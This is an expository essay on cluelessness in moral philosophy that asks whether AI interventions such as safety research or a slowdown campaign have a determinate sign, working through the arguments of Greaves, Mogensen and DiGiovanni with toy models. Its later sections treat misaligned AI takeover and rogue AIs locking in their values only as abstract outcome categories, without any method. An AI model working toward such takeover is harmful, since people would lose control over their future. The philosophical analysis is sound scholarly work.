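# Long-run cluelessness and the search for robustly good AI interventions

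## The robustness test and the ideas it relies on

People who want the development of artificial intelligence to turn out well do safety research, lobby for regulation, campaign for a slowdown, or build up money and expertise to use later. These are all AI interventions, meaning things someone does to change how AI development turns out. Whether an intervention helps depends on effects that could last for centuries and on what counts as helping. Moral philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for being unable to tell whether an act does more good than harm once all of its effects count. Most of their examples are more ordinary, such as mosquito nets or a woman crossing a road, but the same reasoning applies to AI interventions.

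Suppose a foundation's board must decide whether to fund a campaign to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. One member thinks researchers need the extra time to learn how to keep such systems under control. Another expects chips and know-how to accumulate during the slowdown, so that progress jumps once it ends. She also worries that careful companies will comply while reckless ones catch up. The members also differ in their ethics. One gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live. Another puts people alive today first, some of whom may die waiting for medicines that faster AI progress would have brought. A third dislikes telling people what they may build.

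The board won't settle any of this before the grant deadline, so the members look for a grant that each of them would approve for their own reasons. If they find one, they can fund it without resolving their disagreements. A single donor who is partly persuaded by all these opinions is in much the same position, and has the same motive to look for something that is good according to each of them.

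### Stating the test

The donor is uncertain both about what will happen and about which moral view is correct. The second kind, *moral uncertainty*, can remain even when everyone agrees on the facts. Given both kinds, the donor wants to know the intervention's *sign*, which is positive if the intervention is better than not doing it and negative if it is worse, counting all its effects. The *robustness test* requires the sign to be positive under every moral view and every probability estimate that deserves weight.

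To write this out, let A be the intervention and N the option of not doing it. Let **M** be the set of moral views that deserve weight and **P** the set of probability functions that do, where a probability function gives each way the world might go a number between 0 and 1. The *expected value* of A, or EV(A, *m*, *p*), is what you get by taking the value that view *m* places on each possible outcome of A, multiplying it by the probability of that outcome under *p*, and adding up the results. Then:

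> A passes the robustness test if and only if EV(A, *m*, *p*) > EV(N, *m*, *p*) for every *m* in **M** and every *p* in **P**.

With four moral views and five forecasts, an intervention must satisfy twenty inequalities, and it fails the test if it misses even one. Failing the test does not make an intervention harmful. If the campaign comes out ahead on nineteen and behind on one, it fails, but not pursuing the campaign would fail the same test on nineteen of the twenty.

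The test's result depends on which views and forecasts "deserve weight". Each one added to **M** or **P** adds inequalities and never removes any. Many interventions will pass if a donor includes only her own opinions, but none will if she also includes those of cranks. The test is useful only if **M** and **P** reflect the disagreements that reasonable people still have after thinking hard, and people dispute how large those disagreements are.

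The test also requires a number for each option under each moral view. This is easy for *impartial consequentialism*, the view that actions are right or wrong according to their total consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time, but harder for a view about rights and duties. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a standard solution. For almost any moral theory, philosophers can construct a function that ranks options by how choiceworthy they are on that theory, provided the function may differ from one agent to another. The third board member's dislike of restrictions then becomes a low number for the campaign. Greaves warns that this approach may not suit every theory, and some may fit it only awkwardly.

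### When there is no single probability

With one moral view and one probability function, the donor can decide by calculating the campaign's expected value. Suppose the campaign is worth +100 if the slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe and −100 if it backfires, and doing nothing is worth 0. If *q* is the probability that it helps, the campaign's expected value is 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*), or 200*q* − 100. She should fund it at *q* = 0.6, where the expected value is +20, but not at *q* = 0.45, where it is −10.

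The donor may have read the arguments and find both numbers defensible, with no reason to favor either. On one view, her belief is then imprecise, and no single number captures it. Many philosophers model such beliefs with a *representor*, the set of probability functions that together represent them. As Greaves explains the idea, when the evidence does not single out one function, a rational person keeps all the candidates and stays neutral among them. The donor's representor might contain every function with *q* between 0.4 and 0.7. The campaign's expected value then runs from −20 to +40.

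The donor can't maximize a range of expected values, so they need another rule. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues for *maximality*, on which A is better than B only if A has the higher expected value under every probability function in the representor. Two options are equally good only if their expected values match under every function. The campaign and doing nothing meet neither condition, so they are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Maximality permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every function, so the donor may fund the campaign or not. For someone with one moral view, the robustness test therefore checks whether A is better than N by maximality. A donor with several moral views runs the same check once for each view.

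Greaves calls this rule, maximality, the "liberal criterion", while Mogensen uses "liberal rule" for a stricter one that permits an option only if it comes top, or ties for top, under at least one function. The two rules can give different results. Suppose three options are worth 10, 0 and 4 under one function and 0, 10 and 4 under another. Mogensen's liberal rule forbids the third option because it never comes top, but maximality permits it because neither of the other options beats it under both functions.

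Adding a dollar to one option shows how being incomparable differs from being about equal. Suppose the donor is certain that *q* is exactly 0.5. The campaign is then worth 0, the same as doing nothing, so the two options are tied. Adding a dollar to the campaign's side, worth +1, makes the campaign better. For the donor whose *q* runs from 0.4 to 0.7, the campaign's value ranges from −20 to +40, and the same dollar changes that range to −19 to +41. The new range still lies on both sides of zero, so the two options are still incomparable.

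Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes this pattern as an attitude that is "insensitive to mild sweetening". Someone with this attitude has no preference between A and B. They prefer a sweetened A+ to A and a sweetened B+ to B, but still have no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. For the donor, this means that one more expert endorsement of the campaign may still leave her with no verdict, even though it is evidence and should slightly shift every function in her representor.

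Adding the dollar makes the campaign better by 1 under every function, so maximality rules out the plain campaign once both are on offer. A donor who has no idea whether a campaign is better than nothing may therefore still know that one version of it is better than another. A sweetener above +20 would lift her whole range over zero, so she would know that the campaign is better than nothing.

Mogensen's case for maximality is modest. He argues that every rule he considers has some defect and that none is better than maximality all things considered, so nobody is in a position to rule it out. Its main attraction is that it doesn't impose a preference between two options when the person has none. Mogensen illustrates one of its defects with a pair of bets due to the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you think a claim has a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Bet 1 pays $15 if the claim is false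 and loses $10 if it is true. Bet 2 pays $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet alone has an expected value somewhere between −$5 and +$10, so maximality lets you turn down either. But if you turn down both, you pass up a certain $5, because exactly one of the bets always wins. To call that irrational while keeping maximality, you have to give up the principle that a sequence of rational choices is itself rational.

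A more cautious rule, which ranks each option by its lowest expected value, would have secured the $5 for someone who plans ahead. But following it also means acting as though the most pessimistic estimate of each option were correct, and Mogensen doubts that rationality requires this.

Greaves has a different complaint about maximality. If it merely permits both options, the donor seems to be in the position of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good bales of hay. Most people in that position would just pick one, but they feel more troubled when faced with the campaign. Greaves tentatively prefers a variant on which it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible, because this gives someone who wants to act permissibly a reason to be uncomfortable. The sweetening test weakens her complaint a little by showing that the cases differ, since one extra straw would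 settle the donkey's choice while a similarly small improvement would not settle the donor's, but it doesn't explain the discomfort.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

If unknown long-run effects canceled out, the donor could ignore them and calculate with the effects she can foresee. Whether they cancel has been the main question since James Lenman's paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* appeared in 2000. Lenman argued that if consequences determine what people ought to do, then all consequences count, and nearly all of them lie in parts of the future that people know nothing about. Mogensen illustrates the worry with a story from Passau, in Germany. Johann Kühberger, a priest there, told a colleague that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

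Much smaller acts also have long-run effects. Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes where the lady and her helper are at each moment for the rest of the day, so they delay some strangers by a few seconds. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough for a different sperm to reach the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does, good or bad, results in part from the decision to help.

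G. E. Moore in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart in 1973 both suggested that effects die away with time, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of changed lives grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to roughly cancel out. If each effect is like a coin flip that adds or subtracts the same amount, the total's average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. For ten thousand effects, that distance is about eighty times the size of a single effect. Greaves concludes that nobody is entitled to be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady made history go better.

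She accepts all that but denies that it matters for the choice, because expected value guides choice and the unknown effects cancel in expectation. For any story in which helping the old lady leads, through some chain of delays and chance meetings, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is another in which *not* helping her leads to the dictator through the same sort of chain, and there is no reason to believe one more than the other. If each story has probability *r* and the dictator would do harm *D*, the first counts against helping by *rD* and the second counts in favor by *rD*, so they sum to zero. The same goes for every other effect nobody can foresee, which leaves only the foreseeable benefit of getting the old lady safely across the road. Greaves calls such cases *simple* cluelessness, where the unknown effects are enormous but there is no reason to expect them to favor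 one act over the other.

Giving both stories the same *r* relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when people have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle has a bad reputation because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose all you know is that somebody will take a book with a single-colored cover from a shelf. Red gets a probability of one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one tenth if they are ten colors including red. Lenman rejected the principle, and with it the appeal to expected value. Greaves answers that this paradox refutes only an unrestricted version. Anyone who trusts a doctor's estimate of what a test result means already relies on some version of the principle, and the twin stories are a very clear case for it. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle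 of Indifference*, argues that the principle has no independent defense, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

Chappell, in a commentary also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, thinks the dispute over indifference is unnecessary. The possibility of a future Hitler is no reason against saving a child until someone shows that the rescue increases the risk. Lenman had also called it a "sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing an act is trivial. Chappell grants that the two differ, but places the difference in the attitudes we should have. Someone ignorant about vast stakes should feel torn and wish for more information, but may have no reason to act differently. These replies look sufficient for the case of the old lady.

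They help less with the cases Greaves finds troubling, which she calls *complex* cluelessness. In these cases, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend, systematically, to be substantially better than those of the other, and some reasons to think the reverse. It is also unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, the standard estimate of its effectiveness counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But children who survive also affect the size of the population for generations. Mogensen reviews the conflicting research on this. Some studies find that when fewer children die, parents have so many fewer babies that the population grows no faster; others find that births fall by less than the number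 of lives saved. Population growth would strain the natural world, but it would probably also speed up invention, since more people have more ideas. And if a life worth living is good in itself, more such lives may be better.

Any of these changes might slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that, if total well-being is what matters, lowering that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. So a change in that chance far too small for anyone to detect could outweigh the lives of all the children the nets will ever save.

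The twin-story argument fails here because the mirror image of "a bigger population puts more strain on farmland" is "a smaller population puts more strain on farmland", which is plainly less believable. The real counterweight to the farmland argument is the argument about invention, which has its own evidence and its own gaps. So instead of *rD* on each side, there is *r*₁*D*₁ on one and *r*₂*D*₂ on the other, and nobody can pin down any of the four numbers. The two products could balance, but only by coincidence. As Greaves puts it, no remotely plausible principle requires people to split their belief fifty-fifty whenever the arguments about something are inconclusive. The unknown effects therefore stay in the calculation, and the representor is one way to keep track of them.

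Mogensen compares giving to the nets, at about $4.50 each, with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. He concludes that someone who cares only about the impartial good, has suitably imprecise beliefs and follows maximality will not prefer giving to either one over the other. He admits that he can't prove this person's beliefs must be as imprecise as his conclusion requires. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how imprecise a belief should be on given evidence, and his argument relies on the intuition that our evidence about the far future is poor enough to justify that much imprecision. A reader who lacks the intuition can reject the conclusion, although Mogensen thinks the burden of proof is on that reader.

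Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Greaves, on the other hand, points out that choosing a degree course, having children and giving up caffeine all seem to meet her three conditions, yet people make these decisions without much distress. We would worry about someone who couldn't. So perhaps donors who feel paralyzed are overreacting, or perhaps the three conditions don't capture what bothers them.

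The campaign to slow AI is much more like the nets than the old lady. "Safety researchers need time" and "chips will pile up in the meantime" are different arguments with different evidence, so the donor can't assume by symmetry that the unknown effects cancel out. The campaign could still be good or bad on balance, since one argument may be much stronger than the other.

### Two senses of "robust"

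Advocates of particular AI strategies often call them robust, but the word has two easily confused meanings. In one sense, an estimate is robust if its range is narrow and excludes zero. For example, a forecaster might put the benefit of a grant between +4 and +6 and not expect another month of study to change that much. The opposite is a fragile estimate. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, understands complex cluelessness as this kind of fragility. People can estimate long-run effects, on this view, but their estimates would probably change if they thought for longer.

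In its other meaning, a robust verdict is one that does not depend on arbitrary choices, which has little to do with how wide the range is. A donor might think a campaign could turn out anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, with an average of +5, and find that the average stays above zero on every reasonable way of weighing the arguments. Her verdict is robust in this sense, even though she is very uncertain about what will happen. The forecaster with the range of +4 to +6 may have assumed that reckless companies would respond to a slowdown in one particular way, when an equally reasonable assumption would have given −6 to −4. His verdict would then not be robust in this sense, even though his range is narrow and excludes zero, because its sign depends on an arbitrary choice.

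Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that AI interventions have no determinate sign, uses "robustness" to mean robustness against arbitrary choices. The word has the same meaning in the robustness test, where each probability function in **P** stands for one defensible way of weighing the evidence. A critic of the foundation's grant therefore has to show that a way of weighing the arguments that is as reasonable as the supporters' own gives the campaign a negative expected value. Listing disasters that a slowdown might cause isn't enough, because a well-made estimate already includes them, each weighted by its probability.

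## The argument that AI interventions have no determinate sign

Mogensen's comparison of the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation is the best-known attempt to overturn an apparently safe verdict by finding a reasonable way to weigh the evidence against it. The choice between these two charities looks much easier than any choice in AI policy.

Donating to buy malaria nets seems obviously better than donating to Make-A-Wish. Make-A-Wish once let Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukemia, spend a day as Batman's sidekick while thousands of people lined the streets of San Francisco. Two philanthropists paid the cost of about $105,000. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that malaria nets save the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. At that price, the same money would have saved about 23 children.

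### Mogensen's argument, step by step

Mogensen disputes none of these figures. He argues as follows:

1. An impartial donor counts all the consequences of a donation, however distant.
2. Almost all of the difference in expected value between two donations comes from their possible long-run effects.
3. The evidence about those effects is too poor to justify a single probability function, so the donor should have a representor.
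4. The evidence is poor enough that at least one function in the representor gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
5. By maximality, the donor therefore doesn't prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

The claim about long-run effects rests on estimates of how valuable it is to lower the chance of extinction. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, saving one life is worth about as much as lowering that chance by one in ten quadrillion. If saving a child also raises the chance of extinction by more than this, perhaps by straining the environment, the rescue does more harm than good in expectation. Bostrom's less cautious estimates, which allow for people settling other star systems and for minds that run on computers, make the threshold far smaller.

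Showing that some reasonable function favors Make-A-Wish is harder. Such a function might give a fairly high probability to a story in which nets increase the population and the increase makes a catastrophe more likely. Mogensen rests this step largely on intuition, because a general rule that might have supported it has a counterexample. The philosopher Roger White proposed that a person's probabilities should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce, another philosopher, answered with the example of a coin drawn at random from an urn. For every coin in the urn that favors heads by some amount, another favors tails by the same amount. You have no idea how biased your coin is, yet you should give heads a probability of exactly one half. Great ignorance about a mechanism therefore makes beliefs imprecise only when there is no symmetry like the urn's, and the arguments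 about population have none.

A third option can also change the result. Suppose the representor contains two functions. Make-A-Wish is worth 0 under both, the nets +10 under one and −10 under the other, and a third charity +1 under both. Maximality rules out Make-A-Wish, because the third charity beats it under each function, but still permits the nets. Mogensen isn't sure that any real charity beats Make-A-Wish under every function. If the nets are bad under a function because they increase the population, family planning would presumably beat Make-A-Wish under that function. If they are bad for some other reason, something else would beat it, so there may be no single charity that beats it under every function.

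Many effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, accept that long-run effects matter most. They often conclude that donors should fund work aimed directly at extinction risk, including the risk from AI, instead of bed nets. Mogensen doubts that this solves the problem. Nobody has good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aim, or can expect to get it, because the results would take far too long to observe. He adds that the idea of deliberately shaping civilization's future arguably took hold only with Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and Godwin. Without good evidence, donors have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where people can check them.

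On AI, he thinks we should start out skeptical that rationality *requires* an impartial donor to fund such work, and he says the question needs more study. He says he is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are all correct, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain everyone is.

### The reply about reasonable representors

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They estimate that $1 billion spent carefully on AI safety would lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably bad outcome, by at least 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving between a hundred and a trillion lives, depending on how many people they expect the future to hold.

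To see what it would take to overturn this, they construct a very pessimistic set of numbers. Suppose the expected number of future people is only 10¹⁴, the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that probability. Then:

> 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁴ lives per $1 billion, or 0.001 lives per $100

At GiveWell's price, $100 spent on nets saves about 0.02 lives, so the nets would save more. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of numbers unreasonable. They also think that no reasonable representor contains a function on which AI safety work saves so few lives, though they admit this is less clear. If they are right, AI safety work saves more lives than the nets under every function in a reasonable representor, so imprecision doesn't change the ranking.

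DiGiovanni thinks their reply considerably understates how badly such work can backfire. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025), the third essay in a series, develops the point and argues that an impartial donor has no grounds for ranking one strategy above another. The pessimistic calculation multiplies a number of people by a probability and by the share of that probability that the money removes, so the result can be tiny but never negative. Suppose instead that, under one function, the $1 billion raises the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The loss is then between a hundred and a trillion lives per $100. A larger future increases both the possible loss and the possible gain, so its size can't determine the sign.

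Greaves and MacAskill do consider backfire elsewhere in the paper, where they write that it would be overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than making things worse. DiGiovanni can agree with that, because under maximality he needs only one reasonable function on which the work's harms outweigh its benefits.

Mogensen's paper does little to supply that function for AI. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, complains that it leaves out some of the things people should be most clueless about. These include what other civilizations would do with the parts of space that humans might settle, and undiscovered *crucial considerations*, which are facts or arguments that would overturn the verdict if people knew them. Buhler thinks these omissions make it too easy for skeptics to say that our beliefs needn't be so imprecise. DiGiovanni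 builds his argument on the undiscovered considerations.

### Three premises about unawareness

*Unawareness* means having conceived of some possible outcomes only coarsely or not at all. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. The benefits of science would probably not have occurred to them, and they might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. Assigning probabilities more carefully wouldn't have helped them much, because they hadn't thought of the outcome that mattered most.

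In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated his argument in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. It has three premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

The argument has three premises. The normative premise is that impartial concern for consequences justifies preferring A to B only if we can argue that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of those consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument that our idealized self would rank A above B, below B or level with it, and A and B are then incomparable. The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two actions' consequences is that coarse, because of unawareness if nothing else. The conclusion is that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring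 one action to another.

The normative premise requires a reason to think that an expected value calculation would favor A if someone could do it, but no one has to do it. Appealing to a rule of thumb that is usually good isn't enough without an argument that the rule tracks total consequences. The conceptual premise rejects both precise expected values and always falling back on a best guess. Most of the published criticism DiGiovanni collects targets these two premises, for example by arguing that people have to choose something anyway or that their guesses are at least better than chance.

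The conclusion does not affect other reasons for acting. DiGiovanni says that honesty and compassion can still guide people who have no idea how they affect the world overall. A donor could accept all three premises and still refuse to fund a campaign that lies to the public.

The empirical premise concerns the actual state of our knowledge. DiGiovanni notes that it isn't purely empirical, because how much imprecision a set of facts justifies is partly a philosophical question. The premise covers *any* two actions. When a reader asked whether humans are always clueless, DiGiovanni answered that, from an impartial point of view, we probably are at present. He thought that much more evidence and better concepts might one day let people compare some actions, but that both would be very hard to get.

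*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in an essay competition, disputes this breadth. It rejects the most radical reading of DiGiovanni's claim, on which cluelessness is unconditional. It also objects that nobody has said where the line falls between understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too coarsely. DiGiovanni's 2026 summary does offer a criterion, by which a comparison is too coarse when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. People can apply this to easy cases, but in a hard case they may disagree about which choices are arbitrary. The dispute over breadth matters less for AI than it seems to, because even if we can compare a few pairs of actions, we could still understand a campaign to slow AI too coarsely to trust a best guess about it.

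### The catch-all and biased sampling

DiGiovanni uses a version of expected value for people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete, which he calls *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. The donor starts with the hypotheses she is aware of, each a rough description that fits many possible worlds, such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes over" (one whose goals conflict with ours). She then adds the *catch-all hypothesis*, which covers every world that her other hypotheses leave out.

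Next, she thinks of more specific versions of each hypothesis and gives each version a value. In a takeover, the superintelligence might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the territory. Since she can't say exactly how likely each version is, she uses several probability functions. One might give the paperclip version a probability of 0.8 and the 1% version 0.2, while another does the reverse. If the paperclip version is worth 0 and the 1% version is worth 1, the takeover hypothesis has an expected value of 0.2 under the first function and 0.8 under the second. Repeating this for every hypothesis gives her a set of expected values for each strategy. She then compares the strategies by maximality.

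It is difficult to decide what to put in the catch-all. If it affected all strategies equally, the donor could leave it out. Greaves and MacAskill accept including a catch-all and don't think it requires any deep change in how people calculate expected value. DiGiovanni replies that any balance breaks down as soon as someone discovers a new consideration.

His example is advocacy for the welfare of digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences. Suppose a supporter learns that this advocacy could make it easier for misaligned AIs to take over by exploiting people's sympathy. This is a reason against the advocacy, but it may also be a sign of further risks she hasn't noticed. To judge how strong a sign it is, she would need to know how likely she was to find this risk given each of the many things the catch-all might contain, and she has no good way to estimate that.

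Robi Rahman, a reader of the 2026 summary, saw this as good news. He argued that if discoveries tell us which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the results. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear. He distinguished this from having no evidence, in which case it might have been justified to assume that the unknowns cancel out.

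Another problem is *biased sampling*, since the considerations people think of may not be typical of all those that exist. DiGiovanni suggests that people who like to act may more easily think of reasons in favor of interventions, while timid people may more easily think of dangers. People also pick up ideas from friends and from whatever they happen to read, and an early mistake can spread through a community.

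Suppose a research team has found twelve considerations in favor of an AI intervention and six against, all of equal weight. If the team notices 15% of each kind, there are 80 in favor and 40 against in total. If it notices 30% of those in favor but only 10% of those against, there are 40 in favor and 60 against. The same list is therefore consistent with a positive or a negative sign, depending on the rates at which the team notices each kind. Nobody has measured these rates, and it isn't clear how anybody could.

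In the example, there are twelve favorable considerations and six unfavorable ones, so the sign changes only if favorable ones are more than twice as easy to notice. If the team had spent years looking for ways the intervention could backfire, and had paid outsiders to look too, it could argue that its bias isn't that large. This would be a good defense if all the considerations were of similar size. It is weaker if a single undiscovered consideration could outweigh everything on the list, which DiGiovanni thinks is the case when we try to count effects on everyone who will ever exist.

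### Outcomes too coarse to value

A donor might hope to get rid of the catch-all by dividing the future into categories that together cover every possible future. For example, researchers either succeed or fail in giving AI systems the intended goals, and either one system comes to dominate or several do.

DiGiovanni objects that the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and the donor needs a probability for each, so in practice people can consider only a few questions. DiGiovanni also objects that the categories those few questions produce still don't determine the values that matter.

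He asks how good or bad advocacy for digital minds would be in one such category, where it is hard to tell whether an AI system has experiences. In this category, most people want to keep AIs under tight control but would feel differently if they saw them as persons, and misaligned AIs tend to cooperate more with those who treat them well. Advocacy could then prevent atrocities against AIs and help humans and AIs cooperate, or it could weaken the controls that keep people safe. The description doesn't determine which effect is larger. A donor would have to imagine more specific scenarios within the category, and she couldn't list all of those either, so the category needs its own catch-all.

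Coarse categories can still be useful. "It will rain tomorrow" leaves out almost everything about tomorrow but is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella. A category is too coarse only when the missing details could reverse the comparison. DiGiovanni accepts that people can often compare options well enough in everyday decisions. He claims only that comparisons of total impartial value are much more sensitive to what we leave out.

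### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

People who want to improve the long-term future often pick a terrible outcome, study what causes it, and do whatever seems likely to prevent it. DiGiovanni, who credits Anni Leskelä with the framework, thinks this approach fails unless two conditions hold.

An intervention has *outcome robustness* if moving its target in the intended direction would make the world better overall. An intervention meant to prevent AI takeover has outcome robustness only if a future without takeover is better, counting everyone affected. DiGiovanni doubts that such a future is better, though most people would take it for granted, because "humans settle space" and "AIs settle space" both cover an enormous range of futures, including some in which the humans in charge are cruel.

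An intervention has *implementation robustness* if it moves the target in the intended direction and has no side effects that might outweigh the benefit. Safety research would fail the first condition if it made AI companies complacent and so made AI takeover more likely. It would fail the second if it made takeover less likely but also set off a war between great powers.

Advocates can easily establish one condition and overlook the other. They may argue that AI takeover would be terrible without showing that their project makes it less likely, or show that a technique works in the laboratory without asking how its success would affect competition between companies. DiGiovanni acknowledges in a note that the two conditions are stricter than necessary, because an intervention with uncertain side effects could still be positive if its main benefit clearly outweighed them.

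### A model of one intervention

DiGiovanni applies this to technical AI safety research meant to stop AI systems from taking power away from people. He compares doing this research with not doing it. His model has four possible futures, each of which could soon become permanent. In the *rogue* future, AIs that have disempowered humans lock in their own values and begin to settle space. In the *benevolent* and *malevolent* futures, relatively kind or relatively cruel humans do the same. The *other* future covers everything else, including catastrophes that stop anyone on Earth from settling space.

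The research changes the probability of each future but not how good that future would be. Its total effect is therefore the sum, over the four futures, of the change in probability multiplied by the value:

> Δ*V* = Δ*p*(rogue)·*v*(rogue) + Δ*p*(benevolent)·*v*(benevolent) + Δ*p*(malevolent)·*v*(malevolent) + Δ*p*(other)·*v*(other)

One of the four futures must happen, so the changes in their probabilities add up to zero, and his estimates of the first three changes determine the change for the malevolent future. He scales value so that the value of the rogue future ranges from 0 to 1.

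| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | follows from the others | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The research might make the rogue future up to two percentage points less likely, or it might make that future one point more likely by speeding up AI progress or drawing people away from better safety work. The value of the benevolent future varies widely because humans and AIs might differ in how cooperative they are and in how carefully they think before making their values permanent. *Other* could be worth more than any rogue future, perhaps because an alien civilization would make better use of the space that humans never reach.

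Two percentage points is far more than a single donor could hope for, but this doesn't affect the sign of the total. Dividing all four changes by a million also divides the total by a million, so a negative total stays negative.

DiGiovanni then chooses three pairs of inputs from these ranges. Each cell below gives the change in probability multiplied by the value.

| Case | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Total |
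|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 2.0 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
| A2 | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 0.2 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
| B1 | −0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| B2 | 0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| C1 | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.002 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| C2 | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

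In both A1 and A2, the research makes the rogue future two points less likely. One of those points goes to the benevolent future, 0.9 goes to *other* and 0.1 goes to the malevolent future. The totals are:

> A1: −0.0140 + 0.0200 − 0.0002 + 0 = +0.0058
>
> A2: −0.0140 + 0.0020 − 0.0002 + 0 = −0.0122

A1 and A2 differ only in the value of the benevolent future, which falls from 2.0 to 0.2. DiGiovanni uses this pair to show a failure of outcome robustness, because the benevolent future is better than the rogue one in A1 and worse in A2. But the total reaches zero when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, which is still about twice as much as the rogue one. If the benevolent future were worth 1.0, it would still be better than the rogue future, but the research would do harm, because almost half of the probability it takes from the rogue future goes to *other*, which is worth nothing here. So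 being sure that kind humans would do better than rogue AIs isn't enough to be sure that the research helps.

The research makes the rogue future half a point less likely in B1 but half a point more likely in B2, which is a failure of implementation robustness. The rogue future is worth 0 in both cases, so its term contributes nothing to the expected value. The expected value is lower in B2 because *other*, which is worth 0.5, loses two points of probability there, compared with one in B1.

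C1 and C2 describe research that works as intended, making the rogue future 0.2 points less likely in both cases. In C1 all of this probability goes to the benevolent future. In C2 only a fifth of it does, and the rest goes to *other*, which in this case is worse than the rogue future. The research has a positive total only if more than 37.5% of the displaced probability goes to the benevolent future. A funder can read every paper the researchers publish and still have no idea what that share is.

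### What invented numbers can show

DiGiovanni calls his ranges "wild guesses" and says they are "pulled out of thin air". He thinks this supports his case, since replacing an arbitrary range with a single number would be even more arbitrary. He also rejects averaging the six totals, because the weights would be arbitrary too.

The model therefore shows only that the sign of this kind of research would be indeterminate *if* these were the narrowest ranges that anyone could defend. The ranges don't have to be very wide. In C1 and C2, the inputs that differ do so by less than 0.2 percentage points, and all four values stay the same. Someone who wants to defend the research has to justify narrower ranges for the side effects as well as the main effect.

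It might help to drop his simplifying assumption that the values of the four futures are independent. That assumption lets a donor combine a high value for the rogue future with a low one for the benevolent future, as A2 does. But some of the same things could make both futures good, such as how many happy beings settled space can support. The two values would then tend to rise and fall together, which might rule out combinations like A2. This wouldn't help with the other two pairs, where only the probabilities change.

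A simpler toy case, which DiGiovanni gives elsewhere in the series, shows that even quite favorable assumptions may not be enough to determine an intervention's sign. The intervention moves 10% of probability from the rogue future to the benevolent one and 1% from the rogue future to the malevolent one, so the good change is ten times as likely as the bad one. The donor knows these figures exactly, and she knows that the benevolent future is better than the rogue one, which is better than the malevolent one.

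Suppose the benevolent future is worth 1, the rogue future 0.5 and the malevolent future −0.5. The total effect is then:

> 0.10 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.01 × (−0.5 − 0.5) = 0.05 − 0.01 = +0.04

Now suppose the benevolent future is worth only 0.55, and leave the rest alone:

> 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.5) + 0.01 × (−0.5 − 0.5) = 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005

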